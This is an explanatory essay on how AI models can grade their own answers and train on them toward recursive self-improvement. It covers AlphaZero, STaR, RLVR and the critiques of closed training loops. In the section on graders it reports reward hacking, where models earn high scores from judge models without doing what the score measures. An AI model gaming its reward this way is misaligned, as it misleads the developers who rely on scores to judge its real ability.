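# Self-verification and self-generated training data as the key to recursive AI improvement

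## How a model can learn from its own checked answers

Self-verification means that a model grades its own work. Self-generated training data are the answers, and sometimes also the problems, that a model produces and then learns from. Some researchers think a model that does both reliably could keep improving with little further help from people, because each round of training would make it better at producing the material for the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces this ambition to the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion", made decades before any program could attempt one. The engineering work is recent. The survey covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them appeared in 2026.

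A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which it practises predicting the next token across trillions of tokens from the web and other sources. After pretraining, it can learn from its own answers in a loop. The model, acting as the *generator*, writes several answers to each problem. A *grader*, which can be a program, a model or a person, scores them. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more probable. The adjusted model then answers the next batch of problems.

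This loop needs no human solutions, because the model produces the answers and the grader only selects among them. Suppose a model solves some type of problem one time in five. A grader that can tell the right answers from the wrong ones lets training make the right ones more common. The result depends on how well the grader's scores match the *ground truth*, the correct verdict on an answer, which does not depend on the model in training. It also depends on the generator–verifier gap, which is how much better the answers become, on average, after the grader filters them.

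### AlphaZero

Board games provide the clearest example of the loop. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, without human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. The network starts with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

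Before each move the program runs a search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, preferring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet visited often. The visit counts give a second set of move probabilities, better than the network's own. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way to the end of the game, and the rules settle the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's probabilities and its forecast towards the actual result, by minimising

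*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the result, *v* is the forecast, **p** is the network's move probabilities, and **π** is the search's move probabilities. The last term keeps the parameters *θ* from growing large. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program with a lot of hand-written knowledge, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. It lost none of the 100 games in their match.

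AlphaZero had three advantages that are rare outside games. One was that the rules determine the winner without error and with almost no computation, however strong the players become.

AlphaZero also always had an equally strong opponent, because it played against itself. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little, whereas AlphaZero's opponent started with no more skill than it had and improved at the same pace. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the speed of self-play to this progression from easy to hard. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that drew on 160,000 games by human experts, trained for several months before its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero, which trained only by self-play, surpassed it after 36 hours.

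The remaining advantage was a search that plays better than the network it trains. Without one, the network would be copying its own moves. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes the search as a "policy improvement operator" because it turns a network into a somewhat stronger player, which the network can then be trained to imitate. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move, and according to *Learning to Play*, the search added around 2,000 points to its Elo rating. A 400-point lead on that scale means odds of about ten to one in the stronger player's favor.

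### The same loop in language models

To learn from its own checked answers, a language model has to be pretrained well enough to get some problems right already. A program that emitted random tokens would practically never solve a mathematics problem and earn a reward to learn from, as the blogger ana15 notes in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early version of this method in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. They kept only the reasoning that led to the correct answer and trained the original model on it, then repeated the process using the improved model to write the reasoning. On a five-option multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained to answer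 directly, without reasoning, and GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, reached 73.0% when trained the same way. On school mathematics the gain was small, from 3.1% to 10.7%.

The method had two weaknesses from the start. The first is that a problem the model never solves adds nothing to the next round of training, so progress ends when the model stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues partly solved this by showing the model the correct answer to a failed problem, asking for reasoning that led to it, and then training on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. The second weakness is that the filter checks only the final answer. On a question with five options, a random guess is right one time in five, and the bad reasoning behind a lucky guess goes into the training set. When the researchers made the model's output more random to collect more correct answers, they got more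 correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

The current form of the loop is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly published models, introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly took its scores from a second model that imitated human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with an automatic check. Two months before *Tulu 3*, OpenAI had shown what reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning could do when it announced its model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition whose answers are whole numbers, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published these results without the training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company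 DeepSeek, described a training method.

DeepSeek began with a pretrained model and gave it no examples of human reasoning at this stage. In each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. For mathematics, it had to put its final answer in a set place, where a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format.

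The 16 answers to one question form a group, and each answer's score depends on how the others did. If answer *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its *advantage* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving the format reward aside), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to +3.87, so a correct answer has more influence when correct answers are rare. Wrong answers also affect the update, whereas STaR learned only from successes. To limit each update, DeepSeek capped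 how much it could gain from changing an answer's probability and penalised drift away from a recent copy of the model.

After 10,400 such training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, with more checking and backtracking, though the training did not reward length or checking directly. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

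The method has since been used at a much larger scale. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training steps of 1,568 problems with 16 answers each. The answers average over 100,000 tokens and are often long sessions of programming or computer use. Reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models cost $2.6 million, including 12.7% for grading. That model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

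### Pass@k

The group formula has a blind spot. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean and no answer has an advantage. Such a group teaches nothing, and Xiaomi's engineers filter these groups out. How often that happens depends on a quantity that researchers also use to measure models: *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on a single attempt,

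pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems that suit a small example. Their model Codex wrote a working function for the easiest, adding one to every number in a list, with probability 0.9. For the other two, the probabilities were 0.17 and 0.005. The formula then gives:

| Success rate of one attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@100 |
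|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 8% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 68% | 80% |

All 16 attempts in a group would fail 92% of the time on the hardest problem, and training would gain nothing from those groups. On the easiest problem, all 16 succeed about 19% of the time, which also wastes those groups, so the middle problem is the most useful for training.

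In practice no one knows *p*, so Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers to each problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated what share of all possible selections of *k* answers would include at least one of them. On all 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure depends on having a way to pick out the working program from the hundred, which here was a set of tests. A high pass@100 with a low pass@1 therefore means that the model's outputs include good answers that a grader could find.

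### Where the score comes from

Graders differ in what they base their verdicts on. A *checker* applies fixed rules. The strictest kind is a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Test suites and comparisons with a known answer are looser checkers, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers. Someone also has to produce the tests and answers, whereas the rules of chess are already given. ana15 reviews the reports on several open models and finds that people, or stronger models that had learned from people, supplied the reference answers and much of the test code.

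A *judge* is a model prompted or trained to grade answers, with no guarantee that it is right. It can score work for which no checker exists, such as an essay or a piece of advice. DeepSeek used judges for general helpfulness and trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers that another model had compared. It refused to use them for mathematics and code because its engineers had seen *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the score was meant to measure. Even for general tasks, they used judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use risked the same problem.

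The score can also come from the model's own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer, called a *pseudo-label*, as if it were correct. Answers that matched it scored 1 and all others 0, and training then proceeded as in RLVR. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME without seeing any official solutions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the vote can go wrong. The answer the model tends to give most often may be false, or a different answer may happen to be the most common in a particular sample. Sampling more answers helps with the second problem but not the first.

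This last kind of training is a *closed loop*, in which the model produces every answer, score and correction without any outside signal. AlphaZero used no human games, but its training was not closed in this sense because the rules of the game scored every result. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the sources of the score from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests, judges, and finally a model's own confidence or self-agreement. They find that the improvements researchers have demonstrated tend to be stronger with more reliable sources, though they offer this as a pattern across the literature and not as a measured law.

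A loop can work well and still stop, as STaR did once it ran out of new problems it could solve. In *recursive improvement*, each gain must also make the system better at producing the next one. AlphaZero improved this way within its games, because a better network improved the search, and the better search gave the network better targets to train on. But playing chess did not make it better at designing learning programs.

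## The case that reliable self-grading makes improvement self-sustaining

The argument for self-grading is older than language models. The computer scientist Rich Sutton made it in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), when some of the largest AI projects were databases of facts that people entered by hand. He argued that if an AI system can't check whether it is working properly, a person has to check it and make the repairs.

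Sutton turned this into a general rule, the Verification Principle, which says that a system can build and maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". Relying on people to check the knowledge limits a system's size, because each new fact or rule may conflict with existing ones, and eventually nobody can follow the interactions well enough to find the errors. His slogan for this limit was "Never program anything bigger than your head". One of his examples was Cyc, a project to write down common sense as a database. People could enter the statement that birds have wings, but the database could not check whether it was true.

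The same thing had already happened in computer chess. Early programmers wrote rules for what kind of move to make in each kind of position, but there were too many kinds of position, the rules interfered with one another, and the programs needed constant repair. Programs that searched did better because they could check a move by looking at where it led.

But a program may check its work at one level and not at another. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, verified its moves by search. It could not search to the end of the game, so it needed a formula for scoring the positions where it stopped. Engineers tuned that formula by hand, and Deep Blue never assessed it. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, did assess and improve its own scoring function, which Sutton considered a major strength. AlphaZero later did the same for chess and Go. None of these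 programs had to learn what its moves would do, because the rules of the game determine that. Outside games, the results of an action are uncertain. Sutton's example was taking a bagel to a colleague's office without knowing whether she will be there.

In a note written the day before the essay, Sutton (2001) described what a system would need in order to check itself. A robot with a visual chair detector can't learn from the detector alone that it has mistaken something else for a chair. If the robot can also try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector without help. Sutton also warned that such tests are hard to build. The statement "there is a book on the table" is easy to write, but even part of a test for it, such as the sensations of picking the book up, is very complex to specify.

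### Turning search into training data

Sutton's principle describes a limit on systems that cannot check themselves, but it does not establish that systems that can check themselves will keep improving. The writer Gwern Branwen gave an argument that they would in January 2025, while trying to explain why people at OpenAI sounded so optimistic after the company's reasoning models o1 and o3.

His argument begins with search, which for a language model means working at a problem for a long time, trying approaches and abandoning those that fail. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had often pointed out that even a fairly short but effective search can let a model match one that is hundreds or thousands of times larger. If o1 reaches a right answer after many dead ends, its developers can delete the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution, so that the next model reaches the answer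 with much less search. Because that model starts from a better position, its own searches solve harder problems, and those solutions train the model after it. On this account, a model like o1 is most useful as a producer of training data. A company might sensibly keep its strongest model private and sell a smaller one trained on its output.

Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style players of Hex, a board game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges, and compared the computation used for training with the computation used for search during a game. More search raises playing strength along an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens, and more training raises the whole curve. A player trained with ten times as much computation needs about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, so a hundredfold increase in training would reduce the search needed by a factor of about 225.

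A laboratory therefore can't improve indefinitely by letting one model search for longer. It has to train a better model to guide the search, and Gwern argues that the earlier search has already produced the data for this. When a commenter remarked that Jones had not suggested training larger models on the results of search, Gwern replied that AlphaZero's method already allows it, since in each round developers can train a new network of any size to imitate the current player.

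These curves are better evidence for steady improvement than for accelerating improvement. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises Jones's result, a player's Elo rating rises with the logarithm of the training computation, at the same rate on every size of board. Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in the games Connect Four and Pentago. So if a tenfold increase in computation adds a certain number of points, adding the same number again takes another tenfold increase. A Hex player can't change this, because playing Hex does not make computation cheaper or training methods better, but an AI researcher might do both.

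Gwern was reconstructing OpenAI's optimism and did not fully share it. He wrote that o1's kind of training might be a one-time trick for raising benchmark scores, unless researchers saw real "far transfer", meaning gains on tasks very different from those in training. For example, being good at coding doesn't automatically make a model good at booking plane tickets. He expected progress to level off in areas that lack rules as impossible to cheat as those of Go. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving. He guessed that OpenAI was probably wrong about how far the gains would spread, but thought mastering mathematics and coding alone would still be a huge step. He also wondered whether OpenAI was counting on models with those two skills to do the research that would remove the remaining obstacles.

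Another commenter asked Gwern where the feedback comes from. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but someone who invents a new mathematics problem doesn't know the answer to it. Gwern suggested accepting any route to the right answer at first and demanding rigour later, perhaps as a Lean proof. The commenter objected that this still assumes somebody knows the right answer. If a second model judges the work, the first can't improve beyond the second's knowledge. If people write the problems and answers, they have to keep writing harder ones, and training will never reach problems far beyond what they can write.

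### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei offered a general reason to think feedback is plentiful: many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether the site works.

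Some tasks lack this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose in seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is healthy would take years. Wei argues that people can often create the asymmetry by preparing a way to check answers beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and thorough test cases make a program nearly as easy to check. This also partly addresses Sutton's warning about the effort involved, because a test that takes a lot of work to build may take little work to run a million times.

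Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He gives five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A grader can check a solution within seconds.
3. The grader can check many solutions at the same time.
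4. Its verdicts closely follow the real quality of the solutions.
5. It can rank solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The last condition is the easiest to do without, since averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples also gives a graded score. All five conditions matter because they speed up learning. A diet trial takes several years to give one result, whereas quick, informative results let a model update many times and learn a lot from each update.

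Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and uses the scores to find better ones. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Any proposed arrangement is easy to measure, and the system doesn't need to learn anything it could use elsewhere, because the goal is just one good arrangement. Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of this type within a few years.

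Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to check, and that AI has solved them. But he points out that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so it can't show how much of the progress was due to easy checking. The law also predicts a "jagged edge" rather than runaway growth, with AI much better at checkable tasks than at the rest. The case for self-sustaining improvement needs the further assumption that the checkable tasks include the ones that produce better AI.

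### Companies built on the idea

Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of Salesforce, made that addition in January 2026. "AI is code, and AI can code," he said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), and he argued that closing this loop correctly could automate the scientific method. His company, Recursive Superintelligence, launched publicly in May with more than $650 million and fewer than 30 employees, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). It plans to build AI that improves AI, then extend the approach to other sciences, as The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports. In July, in the press release *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), Socher said the company's research system could already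 "outperform years of human optimization" and that the advantage would compound as its loops ran autonomously. The first results came from three scored benchmarks, the sort of task that Wei's law favours.

Jeff Dean, who had worked at Google for 27 years, announced Discovery Loop, a company with a similar aim, in August 2026. He founded it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, and Google is an investor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop*, Dean describes the approach as automating "the experimental loop". The company will begin with machine-learning research and will be its own first customer, so it can apply any improvement it finds directly to its own work.

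Other companies have started from mathematics, where Lean can do the grading. Harmonic describes its method as automated theorem proving combined with recursive self-improvement. Sequoia, one of its investors, summarized an interview with the founders in *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*. According to that summary, they argue that the improvement could continue indefinitely because mathematical knowledge has no upper bound. Carina Hong, the founder of Axiom, described a loop of two models to Turing Post. A conjecturer proposes new mathematical questions, and a prover tries to answer them. The conjecturer then uses the prover's successes and failures to design the next questions.

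*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes AlphaProof, a Google system that already has some of these parts. AlphaProof learned from millions of problems that software had translated into a formal language. For the hardest problems, it generated millions of related variants and trained on them before answering.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build what he calls a superlearner. His investors Huang and Lin explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the superlearner will have no pretraining and no human examples to imitate, and will learn only from the consequences of its own actions. This is closer to AlphaZero than to any language model, and it fits the programme that Silver and Sutton call the "Era of Experience".

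### The argument in five premises

None of these people sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Checking is easier than producing. A grader can pick out answers that are better than the model's usual ones, so the model has something better to learn from.
2. The grader stays reliable as the model improves. It has to judge harder and less familiar answers, from a model that training has pushed towards whatever scores well.
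3. Training on graded answers raises real ability. The model becomes able to solve new problems, and does not merely solve the old ones more consistently.
4. The model can supply fresh problems. They have to be solvable but not too easy, and each needs some way to grade the answers.
5. The gains carry over to AI research. A model that has improved at mathematics or coding also gets better at designing the training, the graders and the problems for its successor.

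The argument needs all of these premises. If checking were no easier than producing, selection would add nothing. An unreliable grader would reward wrong answers, and more training would make them more common. If training only made a model more consistent, improvement would end once the model reliably gave the best answers it could already produce. A shortage of problems would stop the loop, as it stopped STaR. And if the gains never reached AI research, the result could be a model that is superb at mathematics but does nothing to improve the next model.

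Even if all five premises are true, improvement can level off. Suppose the first round of training adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The total gain never passes 50 points. If each round adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit, and if each adds more, growth accelerates. The premises don't determine which of these will happen. Jones's curves suggest shrinking returns on a fixed amount of computation. The usual reply relies on the fifth premise and holds that a model that does AI research could find ways to get more from the same amount.

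### The strong and moderate versions

People who accept all five premises can still disagree about what should do the grading. In the strong version, the model uses only its own judgement to pick its best answers, then trains on them in a closed loop. Nobody has to build a checker, and the method would work on anything the model can judge, including legal advice and novels. The risk lies mainly in the second premise. If the model grades by a wrong standard, training will make it produce more answers that meet that standard.

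In the moderate version, automatic checks are enough. Proof checkers, test suites, simulators and measured results replace human graders, but each new kind of task needs a new check. ana15 argues that improvement can't take off while it depends on human labellers. It also expects people to keep writing tasks and tests if progress stays within checkable domains. The moderate version therefore most needs support for the fourth and fifth premises, which concern where new problems with checks will come from and whether enough of AI research is checkable.

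Most of the people described here are closer to the moderate version. Sutton wanted a system to run its own tests, but his robot finds out what a chair is by sitting on it. Wei's answer keys and test cases are automatic checks, and so is Lean. Recursive is harder to place. Its founders talk of AI that improves by analysing its own performance, which could mean either version, but their first results relied on benchmark scores. Support for the strong version comes mainly from experiments such as the one by Zuo and colleagues, in which a model's most common answer replaced the official solution.

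The two versions overlap when a model writes the checks. To train Olmo 3, an openly published language model, its developers had another model generate programming problems with solutions and test cases, and kept the examples in which the solution passed the tests, as ana15 describes. A program ran the tests and determined exactly whether each solution passed, but whether the tests checked for the right thing still depended on the model that wrote them.

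## Three rival views of what limits self-improvement

Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Some object to the closed loop because they think a model can't learn anything new about the world from its own output. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to produce their own training data but want it scored against real-world outcomes. Others think some other input would still be scarce even with perfect grading.

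### Closed loops run dry

The first objection rests on a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. *Mutual information*, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the amount by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*, usually measured in bits. Suppose that someone computes *Z* from *Y* without looking at *X* again. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

For example, if a camera takes a blurred photograph *Y* of a number plate *X*, no edited version *Z* can contain more information about the plate than the photograph did.

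Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to a training loop. Let *X* be the ability that the model is trying to acquire, treated as a random variable, and let *P*ₜ be the model's parameters in round *t*. The model generates data *Q*ₜ, and training combines *P*ₜ and *Q*ₜ into the new parameters *P*ₜ₊₁. Assume that neither step uses any outside information about *X*, and that the random choices in both steps have nothing to do with *X*. Then *Q*ₜ has no information about *X* that *P*ₜ lacked, so

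*I*(*P*ₜ₊₁; *X*) ≤ *I*(*P*ₜ, *Q*ₜ; *X*) = *I*(*P*ₜ; *X*)

The same holds in every later round, no matter how good the generation and training methods are. But the proof no longer applies once the loop includes outside data or correct verdicts.

A related argument concerns direction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a successor *R* that learns only to imitate samples from its predecessor *Q*. Its average loss is

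*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

The first term is the randomness of *Q*'s output, which training can't change. The second measures how far *R* differs from *Q* and is zero, its minimum, when the two are identical, so a perfect student would be a copy of *Q*. A real student is trained on a finite sample and misses some rare outputs. If each generation is trained only on *N* samples from the previous one, the chance that two random outputs differ shrinks by a fraction 1/*N* per generation on average, which is one route to model collapse.

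A small and shrinking share of outside data can correct such drift. In the simplest model that Zenil and colleagues study, which ignores sampling noise, each round mixes some real data into the training set. The model still converges on the real distribution even if the share of real data falls towards zero, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but the sum of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on is finite, so half of the original error remains permanently.

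AlphaZero is the obvious difficulty for the objection. Its rules and learning program are short, yet its trained network holds megabytes of chess knowledge that nobody put there. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to the classical theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every position from the rules of chess, so playing games would add nothing. A learner with limited time can get far more from the results of millions of games than from the rules alone.

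Zenil and colleagues accept this point and give an example small enough to calculate. Suppose a learner wants to find the only 1 in a list of 1,024 digits, where the rest are zeros. The full list contains all 10 bits needed to locate it. A learner with time to read only half the list finds the 1 half the time and gains 10 bits. Otherwise it halves the possibilities and gains 1 bit, so the average gain is 5.5 bits. Reading more of the list raises the average, up to a limit of 10 bits.

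Finzi and colleagues go further and propose a different measure of information. Among all the programs *P* that run within a given time limit, they choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data *X* with its help. When their sum is smallest, the first term measures the structure that an observer with that much time can learn, called *epiplexity*, and the second measures the part of the data that still looks random to that observer. By this measure, computation can create information.

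Computation can also create noise. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule, which updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. One rule produced a periodic pattern, which the model quickly learned completely. Another produced results that looked random, and the model made no progress. Under a third, the predictions kept improving with more training. Generating the data took the same amount of computation for all three rules.

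How far the objection holds depends on what the model is supposed to learn. If the training data doesn't show whether a drug works or whether a colleague is in her office, the model can't find out by thinking, because either answer was possible. A theorem follows necessarily from axioms the model already has, so the model needs computation but no further facts. Lack of information therefore doesn't limit a model that judges its own proofs in mathematics, though the model can still judge them wrongly.

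The reply still requires something to separate the useful results of computation from the useless ones. The rules do this in chess, and a proof checker can do it in mathematics, so Zenil and colleagues count neither case as a closed loop. The objection therefore hardly affects the moderate version of the case for self-grading, but it limits the strong version wherever the answers depend on facts about the world.

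The inequality does not show how far below the ceiling a model starts. Wang and colleagues ran their own closed loop on a 4-billion-parameter model, using pseudo-labels to grade answers. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, which suggests that it had been making poor use of what it already contained.

Such gains tend not to last. Wang and colleagues ran six existing self-training methods for 15 rounds each, and every time accuracy rose, levelled off and fell. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and that even programs that rewrite their own code still depend on outside benchmarks. But the inequality doesn't explain the decline, since a loop that gains no information could stay at the same accuracy.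 An outside signal evidently doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. The run that Wang and colleagues examined most closely graded answers against the official solutions, yet its accuracy fell from 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9% in round 15, and the number of different correct solutions the model found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

### The world as grader

Experts who score an AI system's advice usually judge it before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it limits what the system can learn, because the system cannot discover strategies the expert doesn't appreciate. They want *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, someone should bake a cake and say whether it tastes good, rather than ask an expert to assess the recipe. A health assistant could draw its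 reward from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

Silver and Sutton's complaint about human graders applies just as well to a model that has learned its standards from people. They imagine an AI trained on human reasoning from earlier periods. One trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by running experiments and changing their principles when the results disagreed. Without such testing, Silver and Sutton write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

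The "world" in Silver and Sutton's argument can be software, such as a formal proof system. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with such a system. They also argue that any fixed recipe for synthetic data soon falls behind a model that is getting stronger, whereas experience gets richer as the model improves. So they agree with the moderate version about mathematics, but they are more optimistic about other subjects because they think the world already supplies plenty of signals, such as costs, error rates, sales and energy use, without anyone having to build a test.

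An agent with many signals needs a way to choose among them, since it can raise some, such as sales or "likes", in ways that nobody wants. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. To improve someone's fitness, it might reward some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust that combination according to the user's satisfaction. But this network is itself a judge, and if it picks the wrong measurements, the user may not notice for some time. Many consequences also arrive too slowly to train on, as with the diet in Wei's example. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents, though successful in games, never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems. They think that agents able to use computers and reason in language can now do so, but in 2025 this was a research programme with few results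 outside mathematics and code.

Sutton has since sharpened his criticism of language models, which he considers a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he also calls synthetic data "a big mistake". They cite the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation. A program that generates synthetic data therefore describes a small world that is partly wrong. Javed adds that somebody has to judge which synthetic data are good. For example, to train a drone to navigate by echolocation, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to design the data.

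The interviewer replied that self-driving car companies have succeeded by training largely in simulation. Javed answered that teams of engineers keep correcting those simulations after comparing them with real driving. He doesn't object to simulators that an agent learns from its own experience, because the agent can correct them itself. His view restates Sutton's Verification Principle but emphasizes where the corrections come from.

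The argument is much stronger for drones than for proofs, because a simulated gust of wind only approximates a real one, while a synthetic proof that Lean accepts is a real proof. Javed's point about human choice also applies to mathematics, where people still select many of the problems, but there it concerns the supply of problems, not the accuracy of the grading.

### Shortages other than grading

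The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that AI will keep speeding up AI research without setting off an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that recursive improvement requires a closed, self-amplifying loop that doesn't lose efficiency as it runs, and he expects friction to undermine all three properties. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but a better number often doesn't make a model more useful, and leading researchers have to balance many goals at once. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can direct three or four at a time, but few people could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day, and copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert also expects people to keep competing for computers. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential. *Confronting the Limits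 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. This is evidence against Lambert's view, but Salvaggio points out that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* identifies choosing what to work on as the main remaining gap. The company reports that its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. It doubts that this will stop progress, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The gap could still limit the speed of progress. By Amdahl's law, if people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process runs at most 20 times faster.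 To test whether models' judgement is improving, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. A judge model given the outcome of each session preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Salvaggio cites a less encouraging study, in which agents attempted the research questions of unpublished papers. They could set up experiments but failed to change course when an approach was plainly not working.

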